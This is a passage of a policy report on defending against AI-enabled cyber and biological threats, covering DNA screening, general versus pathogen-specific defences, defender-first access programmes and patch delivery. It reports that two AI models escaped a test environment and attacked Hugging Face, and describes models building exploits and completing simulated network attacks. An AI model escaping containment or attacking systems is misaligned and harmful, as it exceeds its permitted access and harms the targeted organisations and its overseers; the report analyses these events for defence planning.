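A company that wants to release a model early has a reason to praise resilience, because other people pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but a hospital that has to pay for new security might disagree. Toner says that anyone who takes her argument as a reason to relax has misunderstood it, but that will not restrain a company that finds the argument convenient. A better safeguard is to count a defence towards release only if someone outside the company has tested it. Donating to a security fund would then not let a developer release a model sooner.

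The opposite worry is that restriction makes people complacent. The Stimson Center argues that controlling access diverts money and attention from fixing weak systems. It points out that the June order was specific about screening models but vague about improving security. The proposed CISA cut fits this view, though the administration might have wanted the cut anyway. But the defenders who got restricted access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, which is evidence against the argument. The Stimson Center itself acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for that model.

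An end date would help with both problems. A government could announce that a capability will stay restricted for six months and list what each utility must finish by the end of the fifth month. The developer could not release the capability early based on a promise, and the utilities could not count on the restriction to protect them indefinitely. If the utilities missed the deadline, the government might extend the restriction, but only until an equivalent open model appeared.

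### Danger before release

The attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI models can be dangerous before their developers decide whether to release them. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them not yet public, had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack. In a commentary for Fortune that month, Toner (2026) argued that testing models only before release does not cover how companies use them internally. She proposed running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. Later, regulators might work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in large banks.

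Toner did not discuss adaptation buffers in the commentary, but the attack is a problem for them and for nonproliferation. Both approaches treat a capability as fairly safe while only its developer has it, yet Hugging Face had no buffer against the unreleased model. Defences that don't depend on who the attacker is would still have applied. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack.

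## Choosing between general defences and defences against one threat

A good respirator gives a nurse some protection against a new airborne virus, even before anyone has identified it. A vaccine usually protects people much better, but only against one disease and sometimes its close relatives. The respirator is a threat-agnostic defence, which works against many threats, including unidentified ones, and the vaccine is a threat-specific defence, built against one identified threat.

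AI makes it harder to choose between general defences and defences against one threat. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If more people can attempt an attack, planners have less idea which pathogen to expect. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise "pathogen-agnostic" measures. Toner, who says she is not an expert in biosecurity, lists both kinds of defence.

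### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real researcher. The sequence check is threat-specific because it depends on the database. The customer check is more general, since a buyer with a false name and no laboratory looks suspicious whatever they order.

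The United States issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the rules. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use software that the US standards agency, NIST, has tested. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

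It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration can change it, as has happened before. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, and made screening a condition of federal funding in 2024. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules, and the replacement arrived 15 months late. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leaders of DNA companies in a letter asking for such a law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a page by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

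Britain relies on voluntary guidance that the UK government published in October 2024. The EU had no law on buying synthetic DNA as of June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU Biotech Act*.

Suppliers pay for screening, so a company that skips it can undercut the others. Free software reduces the cost, but staff still have to investigate flagged orders. Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written by Sentinel Bio staff, also calls for rules that keep attackers from knowing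 which suppliers are lax, because even if the 80% target is met, attackers could order from the rest.

AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software, and developers have updated it. Monrad and colleagues expect more updates and say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable. Regulators can also make screening less dependent on lists of known threats. The 2024 US rules would have extended screening in October 2026 beyond sequences that resemble known threats to others that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not published the promised guidance (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

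Even supporters of screening see it as only part of a defence. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called it one tool among many and asked for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the US policy.

### Vaccines and drugs for listed pathogens

A government can stockpile a vaccine or drug only for a disease it already knows. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977. Preparing vaccines for many diseases is expensive. In 2018, Gouglas and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that taking at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through mid-stage trials would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. Large trials and factories would add to that cost.

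Some of these products help against related diseases. Health workers gave a smallpox vaccine during the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. A study of US health records found that two doses cut mpox cases needing medical care by 66%.

Regulators approved tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, on the basis of animal studies because nobody could test it on people with smallpox. When researchers tried it on mpox patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it did not heal their sores any faster than a placebo. But only 1.7% of patients in the trial died, whether or not they received the drug, compared with at least 3.6% of all reported mpox patients in the country. The US National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, credited good hospital care for the lower death rate, though some of the gap may be due to differences between patients who join trials and those who don't.

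### Respirators, cleaner air and ultraviolet light

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles if it fits tightly. Disposable ones cost about a dollar, while reusable rubber ones cost tens of dollars but last for years. The largest community trial of mask wearing included about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic and used mostly surgical masks. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) found that free masks and encouragement raised proper use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. If the benefit grew in proportion to use, getting everyone to wear a mask would have cut infections by roughly 30%.

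A 2023 Cochrane review pooled trials of masks in the community and found little or no difference in respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief later called the results inconclusive on whether promoting masks slows the spread of infection. The trials mostly tested whether telling people to wear masks works, and many people did not wear them. Low mask use matters more to a government planning for the public than to a hospital that can check the fit of every nurse's mask.

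Governments pay a great deal for protective equipment if they wait for an emergency. Britain's Public Accounts Committee found that the health department lost 75% of the £12 billion it spent on protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic to inflated prices and items that did not meet requirements. In March 2020 US officials said their stockpile held about 1% of the respirators that a severe pandemic would require. Buying early costs less per item, but respirators expire, so a stockpile needs funding every year.

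Ventilation and filters dilute or remove infectious particles from indoor air. In a Cambridge hospital, researchers found the COVID-19 virus in a ward's air on all five days before they switched on portable filters, and on none of the five days while the filters ran. This does not show that fewer people fell ill. In Italy, Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms and found that the risk of infection was roughly three-quarters lower in those with mechanical ventilation. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the schools may explain part of the gap.

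A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars, while a new ventilation system can cost a school far more. Since 2023, the CDC has advised building owners to aim for at least five changes of clean air per hour, but this is not binding, and many older buildings fall well short.

Germicidal ultraviolet light kills or disables microbes by damaging their genetic material. Older lamps have to shine above people's heads, because their light can hurt eyes and skin. In a hospital in Peru, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and 35% of them became infected. With ultraviolet lamps on in the ward, only 9.5% did. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine directly into occupied rooms. In one room-sized test chamber, they cut airborne bacteria by about 98%. They also produce some ozone, which building managers have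 to ventilate away.

Results in ordinary buildings are weaker. Researchers put ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and found no significant difference on their main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer infections. Residents may have infected one another in rooms without lamps. Some tuberculosis clinics and shelters use ultraviolet light, but few offices or schools do.

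### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen or a short list. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known sequences, so it can also detect an unfamiliar pathogen. Chinese scientists used it to identify the COVID-19 virus in a single patient's lung fluid. A hospital laboratory in San Francisco used it to test 4,828 samples of fluid from around the brain and spine over seven years. Sequencing detected 63% of infections and rarely gave a false positive. Among the infections where its results could be compared with other tests, 22% were found by sequencing alone. Each test cost a few thousand dollars, so doctors mostly saved it for patients they could not otherwise diagnose.

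Testing sewage is a cheaper way to monitor a whole city. In 2022 British scientists used a test specific to poliovirus to find it in London's sewage, and health officials offered boosters to children aged one to nine before anyone was paralysed. Looking for new viruses by sequencing everything in sewage is harder, because a new virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material and laboratories must sequence huge amounts to notice it early. The United States tests wastewater at more than 1,000 sites, mostly for listed pathogens, and untargeted sequencing is much rarer.

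Detection reduces transmission only if a health agency has respirators to hand out or the authority to act on an alarm that may be false.

### Two imperfect measures

Suppose that each person with a new airborne virus infects 3 others, and that respirators and air cleaning each cut transmission by 45%. If the two work independently, each case infects:

**3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91 others**

Because the reproduction number is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. One measure alone would leave it at 1.65, and the outbreak would keep growing. The 45% is optimistic for masks, judging by the Bangladesh trial, though well-fitted respirators may do better.

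If each measure operates in only 80% of the places where people infect one another, each cuts overall transmission by 36%, and the reproduction number rises to 3 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 1.23. The table follows an outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases through ten rounds of infection, ignoring the immunity people gain by catching the virus.

| Measures in use | Others infected by each case | Cases in the tenth round |
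|---|---|---|
| One, everywhere | 1.65 | About 150,000 |
| Two, everywhere | 0.91 | About 380 |
| Two, in 80% of places | 1.23 | About 7,800 |
| Three, in 80% of places | 0.79 | About 90 |
| Three, in 60% of places | 1.17 | About 4,700 |

With two measures, the outbreak shrinks only if both operate in more than 94% of places. A third measure lowers that threshold to 68%. For a country that cannot get near-perfect compliance, adding a mediocre third measure may be easier than perfecting the first two. Air cleaning has an advantage because it works without anyone remembering to use it.

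The same places may also lack both measures. If 80% of places have both and the other 20% have neither, each case infects about 1.33 others instead of 1.23. A poor school district, for example, might have neither filters nor masks, and the virus would spread fastest there. Planners can reduce spread more for the same money by putting the second measure where the first is missing.

### The same choice in software

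Patching a software flaw is a threat-specific defence. It works very well against that flaw but does nothing about the next one. If criminals are already using the flaw, a utility should patch it that day.

General defences remove whole classes of flaws or limit what any flaw can do. Many serious flaws arise because programs written in older languages, such as C, let an attacker read or overwrite a computer's memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google started writing much of Android's new code in such languages, and by its own count memory errors fell from 76% of security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It left most of the old code alone, which made the change affordable.

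Separated networks limit the damage from flaws that remain, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years in the 2000s, including building the tools. AI tools that write proofs may greatly reduce that work. Until they do, full proofs make more sense for the controller of a chemical valve than for a hospital's booking system.

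### Dividing a budget

Suppose the same money buys either a vaccine stockpile that prevents 90% of deaths from one pathogen, or general measures that prevent 40% of deaths from any airborne pathogen. If all outbreaks would be equally deadly, the vaccine is better when there is more than a 44% chance that the next one involves its pathogen (0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44). Few planners could justifiably put the chance that high for an engineered pathogen.

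Attackers can also change their plans. A planner might put the chance that an attack would use the vaccine's target pathogen at 60% before buying the vaccine, but if half of the attackers who would have used it hear about the vaccine and switch, the chance falls to 30%. The vaccine would then prevent only 27% of expected deaths. Forcing attackers to switch can still make the country much safer if the vaccine rules out the deadliest pathogen and they have to settle for one that would kill a tenth as many people.

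Everyday benefits can also offset part of the cost of a defence. If a school system spends 100 million a year on air cleaning and saves 70 million because fewer pupils and teachers catch ordinary colds, its protection against a pandemic costs a net 30 million a year. But the trials do not yet show savings that large, so a finance ministry should test for them in some schools first. Filters also remove wildfire smoke and dust, and that effect is easier to measure.

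Delivery time matters here too. The next table compares it for the main measures, along with what each assumes about the threat.

| Measure | What it assumes | When it helps | Everyday benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | The attacker has to buy synthetic DNA | Before an attack; full US rules from October 2027 | Little |
| Stockpiled vaccine | The pathogen is on the list, or closely related | Within weeks of an outbreak | Little, unless the disease is circulating |
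| Respirators | The disease spreads through the air, and people wear them | Within days, if a warehouse has them | Protection from smoke and dust |
| Air cleaning and ultraviolet light | The disease spreads through indoor air | From the first day, if already installed | Possibly fewer ordinary infections |
| Untargeted sequencing | The agent has readable DNA or RNA, and someone samples it | Early in an outbreak | Better diagnosis of rare infections |

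The second column supports the objection that general defences are not truly "agnostic", because each assumes something about the threat, usually that it belongs to a class its designers had in mind. A respirator does little against a disease that spreads through food, and sequencing cannot detect a toxin that contains no genetic material. Filters would trap even mirror-image bacteria, a hypothetical form of life that immune systems might fail to recognise, but standard sequencing would probably miss them. Similarly, in software, a proof about a program's code does not cover Spectre, a family of attacks on processor flaws that researchers announced in 2018, unless the proof also models the processor.

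Relying on this assumption can leave people poorly protected if it is wrong. If only half of the transmission in the earlier example happened through the air, respirators and air cleaning at full use would still leave each case infecting 1.95 others. General defences are therefore safer when they do not all depend on the same assumption. For example, respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps all protect against airborne disease, but a budget spent only on them would provide no defence against contaminated food.

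Specific defences are the better choice when one threat clearly dominates. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the two general measures at full strength would still leave each case infecting at least 3.6. Two doses of vaccine prevent about 97% of measles cases. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox by finding each outbreak and immunising the people around it, which masks could not have achieved. In 2024 Finland offered a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu to workers exposed to infected animals. This was sensible because the virus was already circulating and officials knew who was at risk.

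Some spending falls between the two. A factory that can quickly switch to a new vaccine is a general defence, even though each vaccine it makes is specific. Drugs that work against many viruses, which Toner also suggests, are another example. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen.

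General measures can slow an outbreak during those 100 days. If each round of infection takes five days, there are 20 rounds before the vaccine is ready. If the outbreak again starts from 1,000 cases, one measure at full strength would allow about 22 million new cases in the last round. Two measures in 80% of places would allow about 62,000, and most people would still be uninfected when the first doses arrived.

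## Giving defenders early access and warnings

Defender-first access means giving the people who protect important systems a new AI capability, or a warning about it, before its general release. For example, a company that develops an AI model with new hacking skills can let software makers use it first, so they can start preparing defenses earlier.

Once a browser maker has fixed a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against an updated browser, even with an equally good model. Early access is therefore valuable if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found, and if the fixes reach people's machines before attackers get equally good models.

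Some evidence suggests that defenders with AI find the flaws that attackers would use. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that one of its models found during safety tests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for breaking into software. Five of the six registered attacks on Firefox were then withdrawn, and nobody at the contest broke into the browser. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the fix. If OpenAI is right, several contestants had been relying on the same flaw, but this is only one case.

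Suppose attackers with a new model would find 100 flaws in a widely used program. Defenders who get the model first find 70 of them, the maker fixes 80% of those, and 60% of users install the fixes. The average machine still has:

**100 − (100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 66 flaws**

If defenders found 90 of the flaws, the average would fall to 57. If they found only 70 but 90% of users installed the fixes, the average would fall to 50. An attacker may need only one flaw, so operators also have to limit the damage from the remaining flaws.

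### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

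In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access.

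The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's progress update in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. These organisations were mostly repairing their own code, with paid staff.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so filters that block attackers also hinder defenders. OpenAI therefore placed fewer restrictions on trusted users, and research teams could apply to an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing open-source software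 and critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised hacking models. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits OpenAI to $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, 100 times the February credits. Small water and power utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers get priority, starting in the United States.

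OpenAI used the same levels to stage the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for hacking, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue later. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

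Both companies also look for flaws in open-source software themselves. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts its models' findings up to 2 November 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives totals for Patch the Planet, which the company runs with the security firm Trail of Bits.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 680 with reported flaws | 65 under review |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | 1,885 |
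| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | No figure |
| Patches written for maintainers | No figure | 661 |
| Fixed or accepted by maintainers | 629 | 458 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported and under 2% of those its models flagged. They accepted OpenAI patches equal to 24% of its findings. The comparison is rough because the companies count different things, but it probably helps that OpenAI has Trail of Bits engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, remove duplicates, and often write the patch.

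### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-5194, in how it checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. The model then built an attack that could forge them, so that a criminal's copy of a bank's website would have looked perfectly legitimate.

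Anthropic usually sends such a finding to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers then design a patch. As of May, this took two weeks on average for serious flaws. wolfSSL's maintainers had released their patch by 22 May.

A patch to a library such as wolfSSL reaches a router or other device only after the manufacturer adds the new version to its own software and releases an update, and the owner installs that update. Anthropic's counts end when maintainers release a patch, and the company warns that users may not have installed it.

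An invented timeline for a water utility's remote-access device shows how much time the later steps can take:

| Step | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Firm confirms and reports the flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 14 | 44 |
| Device maker releases an update | 60 | 104 |
| Utility tests and installs it | 45 | 149 |

If AI halves the time maintainers need, the utility is protected a week sooner. If the device maker and the utility halve their times instead, it is protected more than seven weeks sooner. The patch is public from day 44, so attackers can study it for 105 days before the utility is protected.

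Fixes can also fail, so they need testing. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, which router owners still had to install. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

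### More reports than maintainers can handle

In May several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, of which 11 have only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer stepped down in September 2025 as maintainer of libxml2, which many programs use to read data files, after years of work for little income.

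Anthropic's figures show the backlog growing. By 22 May, The Decoder reported, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, leaving 1,499 open. By 2 November, 4,458 were open. Anthropic may have counted some fixed flaws as open, because maintainers do not always announce fixes.

Many findings also wait for outside review before they are reported to maintainers. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November, up from 1,900 in May, an average of about 27 a day. Roughly 28,000 more had neither been reviewed by those firms nor sent straight to maintainers. At that pace, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, so many of those waiting are probably minor.

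People who find a software flaw normally tell the maintainers privately and publish the flaw after a deadline, traditionally 90 days, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who would otherwise ignore a report. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, maintainers get a week.

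Shorter disclosure deadlines make sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But a shorter deadline doesn't help an overworked volunteer write patches faster, and publishing an unfixed flaw makes it easier to attack. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports. It should probably also judge itself on how many deadlines pass without a patch.

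Some of the help now goes directly to maintainers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that in June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, a shared team that responds to security problems in critical open-source projects. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for using AI models, for groups that patch open-source software. A project with one maintainer may need a second person more than it needs credits.

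### Warning people who never use the model

Most hospitals and utilities will never search code for flaws, but they can act on warnings. In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank that notices a new attack can tell its centre, which removes the bank's name and alerts the other members. The Multi-State ISAC does this for thousands of public bodies, including schools, public hospitals and utilities. It lost its federal funding in 2025 and began charging for membership. OpenAI is working with it on a pilot to train public-sector and water-system defenders.

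These centres mostly share signs of attacks that have already happened. Warnings about AI have to come earlier, when only the developer knows what its model can do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under an agreement its members signed in 2025 that covers threats to their models, ways around safeguards and dangerous capabilities. This helps developers learn from each other's mistakes, but water utilities, for example, are not members and need someone to pass on the relevant information.

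Lawyers may advise companies against sharing, partly because competitors who exchange information can face antitrust claims and a company that admits to a flaw can face lawsuits from customers. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection against both when they share signs of attacks or defensive measures. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until the end of January 2026, so companies have to check whether it is in force before relying on it. Even when in force, the Act probably doesn't cover a forecast that a model will soon help novices make a pathogen.

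Secrecy is another barrier. Glasswing's partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. Anthropic loosened these in May so that partners could share findings with other companies and the public, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pushed for this. Government warnings that rely on classified intelligence have a similar problem, because few people at a small utility have security clearance.

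A useful warning gives its readers something to do. "AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous" does not help the night manager of a water utility. A better warning would include:

- **The capability**, in terms that someone can check, such as "can build a working attack on this controller from its published update".
- **The affected products**, with version numbers, so that the utility can search its inventory.
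- **The timing and confidence**, including whether attackers are already using the flaw.
- **The action**, with an alternative for anyone who cannot patch, such as disconnecting the device.
- **The sharing rules**, so that the manager knows whether she can send the warning to the contractor who runs the pumps.

People who receive a warning also need to know what to do first. OpenAI and a team of researchers recently found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the NSA and FBI advised users to patch their systems or take them offline. In IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*, Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable says he would fix systems connected to the internet before a test machine behind five firewalls.

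### Who chooses the defenders

Two private companies decide who counts as a defender, with some US government involvement. Justin Beals, who runs a security start-up, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that limited release is the right instinct but that "opacity is not a security strategy". He also warned that organisations with access become attractive targets. That risk is a reasonable argument for withholding their names, but not for hiding the criteria or the number of refusals. A developer could show an outside auditor the full list and publish only totals by country and sector. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

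Governments can also take access away. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, defenders in other countries lost those models with no time to prepare. An agency that relies on one foreign supplier should have a tested replacement.

Small utilities were mostly absent from the first group. Giving each of them a powerful model would not help much, because few write their own software or have staff to interpret the results. They benefit more when their equipment makers have access, which is one reason for Anthropic to favour suppliers. The utilities still have to install the fixes, however. OpenAI's subsidies include training and technical help, which suits small utilities better than access alone.

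Early access can leave out organisations in poorer countries. When deciding who gets access, Anthropic considers the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could force an organisation to hand it over. These concerns are sensible, but they can exclude a hospital because of the country it is in. The hospital can still use free patches for software it shares with richer countries, but there may be nobody checking the locally written program that runs its pharmacy. National cyber agencies or regional centres could scan such programs for organisations that cannot get access themselves.

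Independent researchers have found many important flaws, but the researchers themselves are hard to verify and have no employer to supervise them. Some of them say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Their complaint becomes more justified as open models improve.

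### Misuse, leaks and sales

Every organisation added to an early-access programme gives attackers another possible way in, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of such an incident in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one is about 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Developers can still offer wide access, but they have to plan for some misuse.

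Early access programmes can reduce the damage from misuse by limiting what members receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch. This makes it harder for customers to ask the model for an attack. Anthropic normally keeps records of direct use so that it can detect misuse, but some organisations are exempt and need strong monitoring of their own.

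The findings are dangerous too, because a thief who copied a developer's list of several thousand unfixed flaws would not need the model. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw now. This helps outsiders check its claims, but the full reports still have to be stored, and every firm that reviews them needs to protect them.

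Early access also has commercial value. A security company that gets a better model months before its rivals can sell a better product, and an AI developer that gives out free credits may win paid contracts later. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The programmes can still help defenders, and the prospect of sales gives developers a reason to keep running them. But a developer that chooses its own customers as "critical defenders" has a conflict of interest, so someone without a stake in the sales should check those choices.

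Attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox fixes in a controlled test, and no rule about who gets early access can prevent this. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which avoids giving attackers the explanation immediately, but anyone can read the changes to an open-source program as soon as they are public. Keeping a flaw secret and unfixed would be worse if attackers are likely to find it themselves. Maintainers can reduce the risk by privately warning major users before releasing the patch and by making updates automatic, so that most machines get the patch within days.

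### Counting fixes that reach machines

Developers often announce how many flaws their models found, but that number tells a funder little about safety. Even counts of fixed flaws differ between sources. Anthropic reported 629 patched flaws in early November. A week later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had counted only 217. Part of the difference may be fixes that maintainers made without a public notice, or that Anthropic has not yet disclosed.

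Accounts of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model differ in a similar way. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the model had built attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and that the owners had patched them. TechCrunch described 948 potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. The difference matters because a prepared patch protects users only if maintainers accept it and users install it.

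A better measure for each flaw is:

**protected share = machines running a tested fix ÷ machines that had the flaw**

A funder should measure the share on the day the capability becomes widely available, or on the best estimate of that day.

Suppose one programme reports 5,000 flaws, maintainers fix 600 of them, and the fixes reach 30% of affected machines in time. That is equivalent to fixing 180 flaws on every affected machine. A second programme reports only 300 flaws, but maintainers fix 250 and the fixes reach 80% of affected machines in time, which is equivalent to fixing 200. The second programme does more good and sends maintainers far fewer reports. This comparison treats all flaws as equally serious, so a real evaluation should give more weight to flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and flaws in essential services.

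Makers of software that updates itself often know which versions their customers run. Researchers can sometimes identify a router's software version over the internet, but for equipment inside a plant they would have to ask the operator or visit. A sample would be enough, so a funder could pick 100 reported flaws at random and follow each for six months, recording when the patch came out, how many machines had installed it and whether it blocked the original attack. Random selection matters because a company choosing its own examples will pick the ones that went well.

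Warnings need a similar test. If a centre alerts 1,000 utilities to a dangerous device, it can call 50 of them two weeks later and ask whether they own the device and what they did about it. If 20 own one and only five have patched or disconnected it, the centre should offer a technician's help with its next warning.

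## Hardening infrastructure and essential services

Even with early warnings, many utilities and hospitals will have unfixed security flaws when a new hacking capability spreads. They can prepare by making their systems harder to reach, limiting how far an intruder gets, and practising how to work without computers. AI models can already do a lot of damage in a network that nobody is defending.

### What AI models did in simulated attacks

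AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

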